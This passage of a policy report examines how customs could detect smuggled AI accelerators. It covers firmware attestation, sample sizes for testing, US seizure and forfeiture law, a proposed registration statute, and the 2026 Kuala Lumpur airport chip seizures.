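3. The chip combines the challenge with measurements of its firmware, signs the result with its private key and returns it.
4. The laptop uses the public key to check the signature. It then checks that Nvidia signed the certificate and has not revoked it, and that the firmware measurements match a version that Nvidia released.
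5. The laptop looks up the public key in the registry and compares the record with the shipment.

The challenge has to be new each time, because otherwise a smuggler could record a genuine chip's reply and play it back from a replica. Only something with the private key can sign a new challenge.

For the last step to work, the registry must store each chip's public key beside the serial number on its label. In the earlier Jakarta example, suppose a module's sticker reads MD-003, but its public key belongs to MD-412. Both modules are registered to the same data centre, so a label check would not reveal the mismatch. Attestation would show that someone had moved a sticker, perhaps by mistake during a repair.

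Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation, since attestation takes more time and resources. That seems right for customs. If the labels show that the shipment is illegal, there is little to gain from turning on the server to confirm it. Attestation is most useful when everything on the outside looks correct but officers still have reason for doubt.

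### Ways to fool attestation

A smuggler could use a fake module, or a small computer hidden in the server, to relay the examiner's challenge over the internet to the real chip, perhaps in Shenzhen, and return its genuine signature. To prevent this, the examiner should disconnect every network cable and test the server where a hidden mobile or satellite connection can't work. Moving the module into a host server that customs owns would be safer still, but it takes longer and increases the risk of damage.

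The other danger is a stolen key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies extraction of the private key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. It would also be a problem at a border, because a replica with a copied key could pass as the original. But a smuggler would have to extract a separate key for each accelerator, probably with expensive laboratory equipment and at some risk of destroying a $50,000 chip. A government might consider that worthwhile, but most resellers wouldn't.

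Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident but need not make it impossible, much as inspectors of nuclear material rely on seals. An examiner at a port can apply this standard by inspecting the chip package for damage as well as checking the signature. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technical safeguards that aren't ready. An officer with the module on a bench therefore has an advantage over someone querying it from another country.

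### What can go wrong at a port

Attestation requires a running chip, which is hard to arrange in a cargo shed. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four electric kettles, and needs strong airflow. Reading the chips' identities takes much less power than training a model, but the server still needs suitable electrical connections. A GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts at full load and uses liquid cooling, so most ports would have no practical way to start it. Instead, the manufacturer could test the rack before packing it, or an inspector could test it after installation.

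Loose accelerators are also awkward to test. An H100 card fits in an ordinary server with enough power and cooling, but an H100 module needs a special baseboard, so customs would have to own a test server for each common type of module. Nvidia built its attestation tools for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a chip processes it, so the test server may also need a processor that supports this feature.

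Some chips don't support this form of attestation. The A100 came out before Nvidia introduced it, and gaming cards generally lack it. If the owner has locked the server with a password, the examiner can demand the password or sometimes avoid needing it by moving the modules to another host.

Broken accelerators are the hardest to verify. Many legitimate shipments of single modules are sent for repair, and a dead module can't sign anything. A smuggler could describe working modules as broken, or damage a cheap replica and send it back in place of the real chip. The examiner can try to power up a supposedly dead module and ask the manufacturer whether it authorised a repair for that serial number. If the module is dead, the repair depot should confirm its identity and report to the registry. Until then, the record should be marked "identity not confirmed".

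### How many accelerators to test

Testing every accelerator in a large consignment would take days, but a random sample may be enough, depending on how many substitutes the examiner is trying to catch.

Suppose that a consignment declares 512 accelerators in 64 servers, but 26 of them, about 5 per cent, are substitutes. They might be replicas, or real accelerators that are not the ones in the registry. The other 486 are as declared. If the examiner picks accelerators at random, the chance that the first is as declared is 486/512. If it is, the chance for the next is 485/511, because one declared accelerator has left the pool. The chance of testing *n* accelerators and missing every substitute is therefore:

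(486/512) × (485/511) × … × ((487 − *n*)/(513 − *n*))

For 55 tests, this comes to about 0.048, so the chance of finding at least one substitute is 95.2 per cent. With 54 tests it is just under 95 per cent. For a consignment of *N* accelerators with *k* substitutes, a good approximation of the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance is:

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

The table gives the exact numbers for 512 accelerators.

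| Substitutes in the consignment | Accelerators to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 52 | 28 |
| 26 | 55 |
| 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 159 |
| 4 | 270 |
| 1 | 487 |

A smuggler who substitutes only one accelerator will therefore usually go undetected when officers test a sample, but gains only one accelerator per consignment. Officers might reasonably accept that risk for an exporter with a good history and test more accelerators when they have a tip.

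The calculation assumes that the test always detects a substitute. If it detects only half of them, the examiner needs to test about 111 accelerators for the same chance of catching one of the 26. If the stickers are perfect copies, the examiner will not find any substitutes by reading labels, even after reading all 512.

The accelerators are packed eight to a server, so a random sample of 55 would be spread over about 38 of the 64 servers, and the examiner would have to unpack and start each of those servers. Once a server is running, the examiner might as well test all eight accelerators inside, so it makes more sense to choose whole servers at random.

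The number of servers the examiner needs to test depends on how the smuggler distributed the substitutes. If 26 servers contain one substitute each, testing 6 servers gives at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the smuggler packed all 26 substitutes into 4 servers, the examiner needs to test 33 for the same chance. Testing 7 servers would find at least one of those 4 only 38 per cent of the time, even though 7 servers contain 56 accelerators. The examiner usually won't know the distribution, so 33 is the safe choice.

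Testing 33 servers at three hours each would take about 100 hours. Several technicians could work at once, but few airports would have the space, power or staff for this. For large consignments, it would be better to test the accelerators before they reach the airport.

### Who should do the testing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) already requires laboratory testing before each shipment of chips that go directly from the United States to buyers in China or Macau under the case-by-case licensing policy. The exporter has to get a certificate from the laboratory and submit it to the bureau.

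The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have the necessary expertise. It can't be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, or have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it must then find another to keep their access to the policy.

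The laboratory checks that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and links to other chips do not exceed the figures in the licence application. All four measures concern performance, although BIS's press statement says the testing will verify "performance and security". The rule does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers, request attestation or seal the crates, so an exporter could have one batch tested and ship another without the certificate showing the switch.

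The laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing, and the rule sets no sample size. A small sample is enough to check the specifications of a uniform batch, since chips of the same model should perform alike, but it can easily miss a few different chips mixed into the batch. In the 512-accelerator example, testing ten would find at least one of the 26 substitutes only about 41 per cent of the time.

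With a few changes, the laboratory could do most of the inspection for customs. It could request attestation from every accelerator, send the results to the registry and close each crate with a numbered seal. At the airport, an officer would check the seals and open a few crates at random. These checks would protect against a swap between the laboratory and the aircraft and let customs check the laboratory's work.

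Morgan Lewis advises exporters to allow extra time and money for the testing, consider trial sessions with a laboratory, and release nothing until BIS has the report. Testing in the United States could also be expensive because chips made in Taiwan would normally have to enter the country before they could go to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), companies that bring covered chips into the United States before selling them abroad will face the 25 per cent tariff.

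An exporter that pays for its own test can also put pressure on the tester. Covering Katy News reports that, in another Operation Gatekeeper case, Benlin Yuan is charged with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. A registry scheme could reduce this pressure if BIS assigned the laboratory and collected the fee.

Outside laboratories can't fully replace customs examinations, because smugglers don't apply for the licence that would send their chips to a laboratory. BIS expects the January rule to bring only about 100 extra licence applications a year. For unexpected finds, customs could keep a small mobile team with test servers and call in the manufacturer when the team is unsure. The team would need roughly what Avellar and Grunewald think US embassies would need to check chips that owners send in, namely secure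 storage, standard intake procedures and trained staff.

### Damage, liability and evidence

An examiner can ruin an accelerator without noticing, because static from a sleeve can damage a circuit and a careless lift can bend a module's connector. It is safest to open servers on an anti-static bench and film the work. Customs should also agree on a procedure with manufacturers in advance, so that an inspection doesn't void the warranty.

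An owner whose server is damaged during an inspection may find it hard to get compensation. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that owners cannot sue the federal government under its general negligence statute when customs officers damage detained goods. Congress later allowed some claims over goods seized for forfeiture, but an ordinary examination doesn't involve a seizure. Another law lets the government settle property claims against law enforcement officers for up to $50,000. That would pay for about one accelerator, while the Earthmade servers averaged about $280,000 each. If customs planned to start up servers routinely, Congress would need to raise the limit or provide insurance so that honest exporters don't bear the cost of official mistakes.

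The examination may also produce evidence for a trial, so the order of work matters. The examiner should photograph the crate, seals and labels before touching them. Starting a server can change its internal logs, so the examiner should take the photographs and read the labels first. The examiner should leave any suspicious sticker in place, because the glue or fingerprints underneath may show who moved it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs with the time and location attached for data centre inspections, and the same practice would suit a cargo shed. Everyone who takes charge of the hardware should sign for it, including the laboratory and any technician from the manufacturer.

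For attestation, the examiner should save the challenge, the signed reply and the certificate. A defence expert can then repeat the signature check without access to the chip. The saved files don't prove which crate the chip came from, so the examiner also needs a continuous video showing the crate number, the module and the laptop screen.

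## Legal grounds for holding, seizing and forfeiting the hardware

When an examiner finds an AI server in a crate declared as network switches, customs needs a legal reason to keep the server. Detention means holding goods while officials settle a question about them. Seizure means taking them into government custody, and forfeiture ends the owner's title to them. The United States has no law against moving an unregistered accelerator, so officials would have to rely on statutes about customs fraud, arms exports and export licences.

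### Searching without a warrant

American officials normally need a warrant to open private property, but courts have long made an exception at the border, including at international airports. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court held that customs officers could remove and take apart a car's fuel tank without suspicion. Taking the lid off a server is hard to distinguish from that search. The Court left open whether a destructive search would require suspicion, which is another reason not to pull heat sinks off modules.

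The car in that case was entering the country. Several federal appeals courts have applied the exception to people and goods leaving, but the Supreme Court has not directly decided the point. A regulation on Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforcement powers also lists border searches among the recognised exceptions to the warrant requirement.

Courts disagree more about searches of data. The appeals court that covers Los Angeles requires reasonable suspicion before a forensic search of a laptop at the border, while the one that covers Miami does not. An examiner who disconnects the server's drives and reads only the accelerators' identifying information isn't reading the owner's files, so the inspection should avoid most of this dispute.

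The regulation also lets BIS officials inspect goods at freight forwarders' premises, bonded warehouses and factories, within constitutional limits. At a forwarder's warehouse far from any border, they would usually need a warrant or the owner's consent.

### How long officials can hold the goods

For imports, the U.S. Code's *Examination of merchandise* section gives customs five working days after the importer presents the goods to release or detain them. If customs detains them, it has another five working days to send a notice giving the reason, the expected length of the detention, the planned tests and any information that might speed up the process.

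If customs has not decided within 30 days of the server's presentation, the law treats the server as excluded from the country. The server stays detained, but the importer can now protest the exclusion. If customs has not answered the protest within another 30 days, the law treats it as denied and the importer can sue. An importer who relies on these deadlines therefore waits about 60 days to get to court. The court can then order the server's release unless customs proves it had a good reason for not deciding.

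Customs can release goods early if the importer posts a bond. This works for most merchandise, but a smuggler might be willing to lose the bond if the accelerators would sell on the grey market for more than the bond amount.

The timetable does not apply when an agency other than customs decides whether goods may enter. If a registry law gave that decision to BIS, importers would lose these deadlines unless the law set new ones.

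BIS officials can detain exports or stop a carrier from loading them, and their regulation sets no time limit. If they can't identify an item, they can take a sample for laboratory analysis, but they must notify the exporter and the recipient by letter. Stopping the loading is often enough at first, because it keeps a server in the country while BIS checks whether it needs a licence.

### Grounds for seizing an export

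Customs' broadest power comes from section 1595a of title 19 of the U.S. Code. Goods that someone exports or tries to export "contrary to law" must "be seized and forfeited". The same provision, which Congress added in 2006, also covers the proceeds or value of the goods and any property used to help export them, so the government can pursue the money if the accelerators are already gone. In Operation Gatekeeper, it seized both hardware and cash.

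The U.S. Code's *Illegal exportation of war materials* section, which dates from 1917, lets officials seize weapons "or other articles" if they have probable cause to believe that someone is exporting them illegally. Congress gave the Commerce Department a similar power in 1997.

The 1917 law also covers articles that "have been exported" illegally, so customs could seize a module that was smuggled to China and later sent back to an American depot for repair. The court in *United States v. One (1) Douglas A--26b Aircraft* quoted this part of the law when it ruled against the owner of a converted bomber, which was subject to State Department licensing.

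The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, passed in 2018, lets the Commerce Department search, detain and seize controlled items. It also provides for forfeiture, which earlier export-control law did not always do. In *Waisbord v. United States*, the owners of seized goods argued that the 1940 export-control law provided only for fines and imprisonment, so any power to forfeit had to come from a 1917 law. That argument would be hard to make under the 2018 law, which also preserves customs' separate powers.

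Knowingly submitting a false export filing is an offence in itself, punishable under title 13 of the U.S. Code by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The fine is small compared with the price of a $280,000 server, but a convicted person can also lose their interest in the goods, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties for unlawful export information activities* (2011). The regulation that applies this law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018), expressly includes carriers and agents such as freight forwarders.

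The U.S. Code's *Smuggling goods from the United States* section sets a maximum of ten years in prison for knowingly exporting goods "contrary to any law or regulation". It also applies to anyone who buys, hides or transports the goods before export, if they know about the plan. In *Smuggling goods from the United States*, TRAC, a research group that collects federal court data, counts 180 prosecutions and 140 convictions under this law in the first half of fiscal 2026. The law covers all kinds of goods, so these figures don't show how many cases involved chips.

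### Grounds for seizing an import

Customs must seize imports that are stolen or smuggled. It may seize goods that need "a license, permit or other authorization" from a federal agency and arrive without one. A registration certificate could count as an authorisation, but only if a law required one for import.

Whether customs can seize misdescribed imports depends on the importer's intent and the type of error. If customs finds an accelerator missing from the invoice and thinks someone left it off to deceive, it can seize everything in the package. If the omission was innocent, customs adds the accelerator's value to the declaration and collects any duty. When the only problem is a wrong tariff code or value, customs can seize the goods only under a separate penalty statute, which allows this in limited circumstances, such as when the importer is insolvent or out of reach.

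Customs can also seize imports that infringe a trademark. A replica server with a copied Nvidia label would probably qualify, but a real Nvidia board sold under an invented brand might not.

### Applying these powers to undeclared accelerators

The table applies current law to the three meanings of "undeclared", assuming that a registry exists but no law makes registration compulsory.

| Problem | Accelerator leaving the US | Accelerator entering the US |
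| --- | --- | --- |
| Misdescribed to customs | CBP can seize it because the export filing is false | CBP can seize it for smuggling or a fraudulent omission, but usually not for a wrong tariff code alone |
| Absent from the registry | CBP probably can't seize it if the filing is truthful and the exporter has any licence needed | CBP probably can't seize it if the declaration is truthful |
| Registered to a different holder or destination | CBP can seize it if other evidence shows theft or a breach of export rules | CBP can seize it if other evidence shows theft or smuggling |

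A false description is the clearest ground for seizure, at least for exports. It should be enough even if the accelerator needed no licence, because the exporter still broke the filing rules. The customs power over illegal exports does not expressly require proof that the exporter knew the filing was false, so a company could lose a server because of a clerk's careless mistake, unless officials chose to return it.

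If an accelerator is truthfully described but missing from the registry, an officer can open the crate and ask whether the export needs a licence. Once BIS confirms that it doesn't, or that the exporter has one, the missing record breaks no law and the officer has no obvious reason to keep the hardware.

If the registry shows a different holder or destination from the shipping documents, officials have a lead to investigate. For example, the licence might name a data centre in Jakarta while the waybill names a warehouse in Hong Kong. Officials could then seize the shipment for breaching the licence. They could do so without a registry, but the registry record would help them notice and prove the breach.

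A mismatch alone may not give officials probable cause, roughly a fair probability based on the facts. In the earlier example of 10,000 consignments, only about one mismatch in 28 involved smuggling, which a judge would probably find too weak. A correction window raised this to about one in four, which is easier to defend. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car containing cocaine and declined to express probable cause as a percentage. A mismatch combined with a false weight or a known smuggler's freight forwarder would be much stronger grounds.

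### Whether BIS could require registration by itself

Congress might not need to pass a new law to make registration a condition of exporting AI accelerators. Title 50 of the U.S. Code already lets the Commerce Department require "identification of items subject to controls", as far as feasible, to help enforce those controls, and demand necessary information from American and foreign companies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could argue that this wording allows it to require registration by regulation. Its existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras is a partial precedent. Exporting an unregistered accelerator would then violate export controls, and officials could use their existing powers to seize it.

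A company could reply that "identification" means a label or serial number, not a duty to report every resale for years. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what a statute allows instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. BIS probably has a better argument under its power to demand "information", which is broader.

A BIS regulation would not settle the rules for imports, because the agency's powers cover exports and transfers abroad. The criminal law on imports is also narrower than the law on exports. The U.S. Code's *Smuggling goods into the United States* section covers goods brought in "contrary to law" but doesn't mention regulations, and appeals courts disagree about when breaking a regulation is "contrary to law". Congress would therefore need to legislate for customs to turn away unregistered accelerators reliably.

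The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would not close this gap, because it does not make export conditional on an entry in the Secretary of Commerce's optional record. It does require a chip security mechanism, so an accelerator shipped without one might be subject to seizure even if the Secretary never created the record.

### What a registration law should contain

The following outline is an illustration, not a published bill.

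1. Nobody may export a listed accelerator, or bring one into the United States, unless its registration record matches the holder and destination of the shipment.
2. An honest failure to register leads to a modest civil fine. Knowingly evading registration, giving false information or altering an accelerator's identity is a crime.
3. Customs may hold a mismatched accelerator for ten working days. It may seize the accelerator if the owner can't explain the mismatch by then, or earlier if it has probable cause to suspect a crime.
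4. Owners have six months to register accelerators they already hold. Shipments already moving when the law takes effect are exempt for 30 days.
5. An owner who corrects an honest error during the hold gets the accelerator back.

The duty should apply to moving an unregistered accelerator, not to possessing one. Under the main forfeiture statute, nobody can claim ownership of "property that it is illegal to possess". If Congress made possession illegal, an innocent buyer could lose the right to contest the forfeiture because of a previous owner's mistake.

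The law also needs different penalties for honest mistakes than for evasion, because registry errors may outnumber smuggling attempts. If every missing record led to forfeiture, a company could lose $280,000 over a mistyped serial number.

Registration can also conflict with the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because the law would have required him to report his own offence. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration information against the registrant in cases about earlier offences, and the Court upheld the revised system in *United States v. Freed* (1971). The problem would be smaller for accelerators because companies can't claim this right, but some resellers are individuals, who can. Current export-control law requires people to comply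 with its enforcement section even if this incriminates them, but it gives a form of immunity to individuals who claim the right.

If Congress wants users to pay for registration, it should authorise the charge in its own clause so that nobody can treat it as a disguised licence fee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not user fees, and that BIS may not charge for considering or issuing export licences. The registration charge would also have to reflect the cost of the service.

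Export-control law already directs agencies with enforcement duties to exchange the information they need, so BIS could probably give customs officers access to the registry by agreement. Restrictions on sharing some census and tax information are another reason to keep registration records separate from statistical filings.

### From seizure to forfeiture

After a seizure, the owner's rights depend heavily on which statute officials use. In 2000, Congress strengthened those rights through section 983 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, but it excluded forfeitures under the customs laws in title 19 and under the 1917 export law. Congress has not added the 2018 export-control law to those exclusions.

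The same server could therefore go through either of two procedures:

| | Customs laws or 1917 export law | 2018 export-control law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written notice to the owner | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of seizure, with possible extensions |
| Time to claim the server before an administrative forfeiture | 20 days from the first published notice | At least 35 days from the mailing of the notice letter |
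| Bond to make that claim | 10% of value, from $250 up to $5,000 | None |
| Government's deadline to sue after a claim | No fixed number of days | 90 days, unless a court extends it |
| Burden of proof | Government shows probable cause, then the owner must disprove the case | Government must show that its case is more likely true than not |
| Defence for innocent owners | None in the statute | Yes, if the owner proves innocence |

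*Federal forfeiture procedure*, a guide from the forfeiture campaign group FEAR, calls the excluded cases "customs carve-out cases". It says the customs procedures also fill gaps in the other route where the two don't conflict.

If CBP seizes a server worth $280,000 for a false export filing, customs regulations reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung* require a receipt at the time of seizure. The receipt should list every serial number. CBP then sends a notice to everyone who appears to have an interest in the server.

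The owner's quickest remedy may be a petition for remission, which asks the government to return the server or reduce the penalty. The owner normally has 30 days to file it and can argue that the false description was an honest mistake. Officials can agree, refuse or return the server for a payment. For illegal imports, they may also let the owner re-export the goods. That would be unwise for a suspicious accelerator, since the owner could try to ship it by another route.

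If nobody claims the server, CBP can declare it forfeited without going to court. Smugglers may choose not to file a claim, because doing so can require them to describe their interest in the server under oath. This administrative procedure is generally limited to seizures worth $500,000 or less, which covers one $280,000 server but not two. The limit doesn't apply to goods whose importation is prohibited, so a law banning imports of unregistered accelerators could let CBP forfeit even a very large unclaimed shipment this way.

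Contested or larger cases go to federal court. Under the customs rules, the government only has to show probable cause, and the owner must then prove that the server isn't forfeitable. Under the 2018 law, the government has to prove its case even if the owner offers no evidence.

The government can't substitute similar property for smuggled hardware as easily as it can for money. A federal rule lets it forfeit identical funds in the same bank account without tracing the original dollars, but the rule covers only cash, similar financial assets and precious metals. If a smuggler has already shipped eight H100s to China, the government can't use this rule to take eight others from the same warehouse. Reliable serial numbers and attestation therefore help in court, as well as at the border, by identifying the specific chips involved in the offense.

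Congress could choose one of the two procedures for registration offences. The 2018 procedure suits cases in which the only problem is a missing record. Congress could leave the customs procedure available for cases in which the shipper also lied about the goods.

### Innocent owners, lenders and front companies

Companies that rent out computing power often borrow against their accelerators. If a company secretly sends them to China, the lender may have known nothing about it. The innocent-owner defence covers mortgages, liens and recorded security interests, so the lender could protect its share under the 2018 law. For example, the court could order the government to pay the lender after selling the servers. A supplier that sold the servers on credit without taking security would have no claim to them under this defence.

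To avoid forfeiture, someone who owned the accelerators at the time of the offence must show that they didn't know about it, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. Someone who bought the accelerators later must have paid for them and had no reasonable cause to believe that they were subject to forfeiture. If a registry let buyers check a serial number in a minute, a company that bought 64 accelerators without checking would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

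The defence also excludes a nominee who has no real control over the property. This should help against front companies if investigators can show who was directing them.

In customs cases, innocent owners must mostly rely on a petition to officials, and the Constitution does not guarantee them a defence. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed the forfeiture of a car that a woman owned jointly with her husband, although she had not known he would use it for a crime. The U.S. Code also lets the government pay certain liens and returned claims from forfeiture funds, up to the property's value when officials seized it.

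Section 983 also allows some owners to get property back before trial if its loss causes substantial hardship, such as stopping a business from operating. The owner needs strong enough local ties that the property will probably still be available for trial. The government can refuse if it needs the property as evidence or if the owner is likely to use it for another crime. A seized AI server will often be evidence, and its owner may be a foreign shell company, so early release would be rare in smuggling cases.

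### The owner's constitutional case

An owner might first object that customs took the server without a hearing. The government can reasonably reply that the server could leave the country while the parties waited for a judge. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about a yacht in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974).

Delay after the seizure is harder to justify. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), a customs case about undeclared cash, the Supreme Court considered the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner had asked for faster action, and whether the owner's defence had been harmed. It accepted an 18-month delay in that case. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), it held that owners are entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate, earlier hearing on whether the government may keep the property in the meantime. Accelerators lose value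 much faster than cash, so the same delay would cost their owner more, though the Court looks mainly at harm to the owner's defence.

An owner who failed to register the hardware but otherwise broke no law may do best to argue that forfeiture is an excessive punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 without reporting it. He had the money lawfully and could have taken it abroad if he had filed a form. The Supreme Court held that forfeiting all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. Someone exporting a lawfully owned server without a registration record could make nearly the same argument.

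The government could reply that *Bajakajian* involved a criminal penalty, and that the Court distinguished it from traditional civil forfeitures of goods under the customs laws. It could also argue that a missing chip record does more damage than a missing currency form, because the registry exists to track each accelerator's location. This reply is convincing for a company that altered 64 serial numbers, but much less so for one that forgot to record a single repair, where a fine would serve the government's purpose.

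The government and the owner of a seized server would also dispute how much of the registry's record should stay secret. Export-control law keeps licensing and enforcement information from the public unless Commerce decides that its release is in the national interest. Before a seizure, the registry could also withhold the details of a mismatch to stop smugglers from testing which numbers pass. Once customs has seized the server, though, the owner needs to see the relevant record to contest the seizure. The government could still remove other companies' names and the details of its targeting rules from that record.

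Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on rules and lets courts review their actions. Owners could still contest a forfeiture in court or raise constitutional objections, but a company whose goods BIS had only detained might have no quick way to reach a judge. A registration law should therefore provide for prompt court review of detentions.

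### Storage, sale and official use

A seized server needs a dry, secure store and anti-static packaging, but falling prices will probably cost more than storage. If a $280,000 server loses 30 per cent of its value each year, its value after 18 months will be:

$280,000 × 0.7^1.5 ≈ $164,000

The owner would have lost about $116,000 even if the government eventually returned the server undamaged. Title 28 of the U.S. Code (2018) lets owners who substantially win a forfeiture case recover reasonable legal fees, but it doesn't generally compensate them for lost value or missed rental income.

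Customs law allows an early sale when storage would greatly reduce the value of seized goods. Officials can arrange the sale themselves if the case qualifies for administrative forfeiture, while larger cases need a court order. An owner who wins the case then gets the proceeds instead of the servers. An owner who needs the hardware for a business might reasonably object. Prosecutors may need some servers as evidence, but they could keep a few and photograph the rest.

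An ordinary auction could put accelerators back into the hands of smugglers. The government should sell only to buyers it has checked, transfer the registration records at the sale and remind buyers that export rules still apply. These conditions would lower the price but serve the purpose of the seizure. Before the sale, the manufacturer should inspect the firmware and officials should remove any customer data.

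Federal agencies could also use forfeited accelerators. The 1917 law requires only weapons to be offered to the Secretary of Defense, so the customs rules on disposal would normally apply to accelerators. Those rules let the government keep property for official use or transfer it to another federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for its laboratories. The government can also share forfeiture proceeds with state, local and foreign agencies that helped. Sharing proceeds rewards cooperation, but it may encourage agencies to pursue valuable hardware instead of serious offenders. Sending the accelerators to an agency that had no part in the seizure would reduce that incentive.

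Destroying a working accelerator makes little sense when the government could use or sell it. Destruction is more reasonable for a worthless replica or a module that nobody can identify. Officials should update the registration record at each step.

### Tracing a seized accelerator

Investigators can look up a seized accelerator's last registered holder in the registry. They should first confirm the accelerator's identity by attestation if possible, because a copied sticker would lead them to the wrong company. They can then ask the holder where the accelerator is, preferably before revealing that they have it.

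A holder who sold the accelerator should have an invoice, a payment and a buyer's name. BIS can demand these records and use them to find the next owner. The holder may still owe a fine for failing to report the sale. A holder who claims the accelerator was stolen should be able to explain why the registry contains no report of the theft. If the holder insists that it is still in the data centre, investigators should visit and test the hardware there, since it may be a replica.

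Being the last registered holder isn't proof of smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current rules, Nvidia and server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew the reseller intended to divert them. A company that knows of suspicious facts must ask questions, and it can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the answers. A registration law could add a simpler civil offence of failing to report a transfer, which wouldn't require proof that the holder knew where the accelerator would end up.

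One seized accelerator can also lead investigators to others. If it came from an order of 512, BIS could ask the holders of the other 511 to account for them, starting with any that went to the same buyer. BIS could also look for orders that used the same address, bank account or freight forwarder.

Investigations are harder abroad, where BIS may need other governments' help to check company records. Prosecuting someone in another country also usually requires an arrest and extradition.

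## Goods in transit, free zones and cooperation between countries

Smugglers often route accelerators through a third country, where the servers wait in an airport warehouse for a flight out. Customs officers there are well placed to intercept the servers because the crates are sitting in a secure building and the officers can open them under their own country's law. The warehouse also has the papers for both flights, so officers can check whether the description or the recipient has changed.

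Customs officers at a transit point know very little about the goods. The servers never enter the local market, so nobody files an ordinary import declaration or pays duty. The only paperwork may be a cargo manifest with a two-word description, and the only local company involved may be a freight forwarder that has never met the buyer. The seller and the buyer are abroad, along with their invoices and bank records. With no duty to collect, the customs service has little reason to spend hours inspecting a crate that is about to leave the country.

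Much transit cargo passes through free zones. A free zone is inside the country, but for most duty purposes the law treats goods there as if they had not arrived. Malaysia's free commercial zones let companies store, split up, repack and relabel consignments. Smugglers need the same services that distributors use every day. Export controls still apply inside the zones, and Malaysia has used them there.

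### The Kuala Lumpur seizures

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting a warehouse in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the servers had arrived by air and that their documents listed Malaysia as a transit destination. On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone.

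| | June seizure | October seizure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value given by customs | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12 million) |
| Value per server | RM735,000 (about $180,000) | RM1.65 million (about $400,000) |
| Declared as | "Computer components" | "Electronic components" |
| Came from | Not disclosed | "An Asian country" |
| Going to | An unnamed country in Asia | An unnamed country in Asia |
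| Called in by investigators | The freight forwarder | A Malaysian firm that facilitated the shipment |

Each October server was worth more than twice as much. They may have held newer chips, but customs has not named the models, and the two valuations may not be based on the same prices.

The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked both shipments to one syndicate. She said it was behind at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The two shipments in the table add up to RM102.4 million, so the other three cases were small unless the true total is well above RM100 million.

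Neither announcement explains why the officers went to those warehouses. They may have been acting on an informer's tip, a scan or a targeting rule, or making a routine visit. If an informer tipped them off, the seizures are poor evidence that customs can find AI servers from shipping data. The officers in October may also have been following leads from June.

Aspalila declined to say exactly where the October servers came from, where the chips were made or where they were going, according to NDTV's *Malaysia Seizes AI Chips Worth $12 Million At Airport*. No arrests had been reported by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*, and no later news of charges seems to have appeared, so the existence of a syndicate is still only alleged.

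If each server held eight accelerators, the two seizures took about 816 off the market. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2025 was 280,000.

Customs also announced an unrelated seizure on 10 June, when officers found 4,760 vape cartridges, suspected of containing methamphetamine, inside computer casings that the sender had declared as computer spare parts. This gives officers a second reason to open crates with vague computer descriptions, and a scanner bought for drug work could also help find AI servers.

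### Malaysia's legal grounds

Malaysia's main law in this area is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls exports, transit and transshipment. Section 9 requires a permit for goods on an official list of strategic items. Customs relied on it in October 2021, when officers acting on information raided a warehouse at Port Klang. They found 25 tonnes of titanium forgings, which they believed were bound for the Middle East. MalaysiaGazette's *Kastam rampas titanium buat komponen kententeraan bernilai RM3.52 juta* (2021) reports that specialists from the defence research institute and the atomic energy licensing board joined the raid. The bill of lading described the titanium truthfully, but the importer or shipping agent had not produced the transshipment form.

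Customs cited section 12, which covers unlisted items intended for "restricted activities", for the AI servers seized in June. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that high-performance American AI chips would need a permit for export, transit or transshipment, and that it was still considering whether to add them to the strategic list. Under the ministry's directives, anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may be used for a restricted activity must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead.

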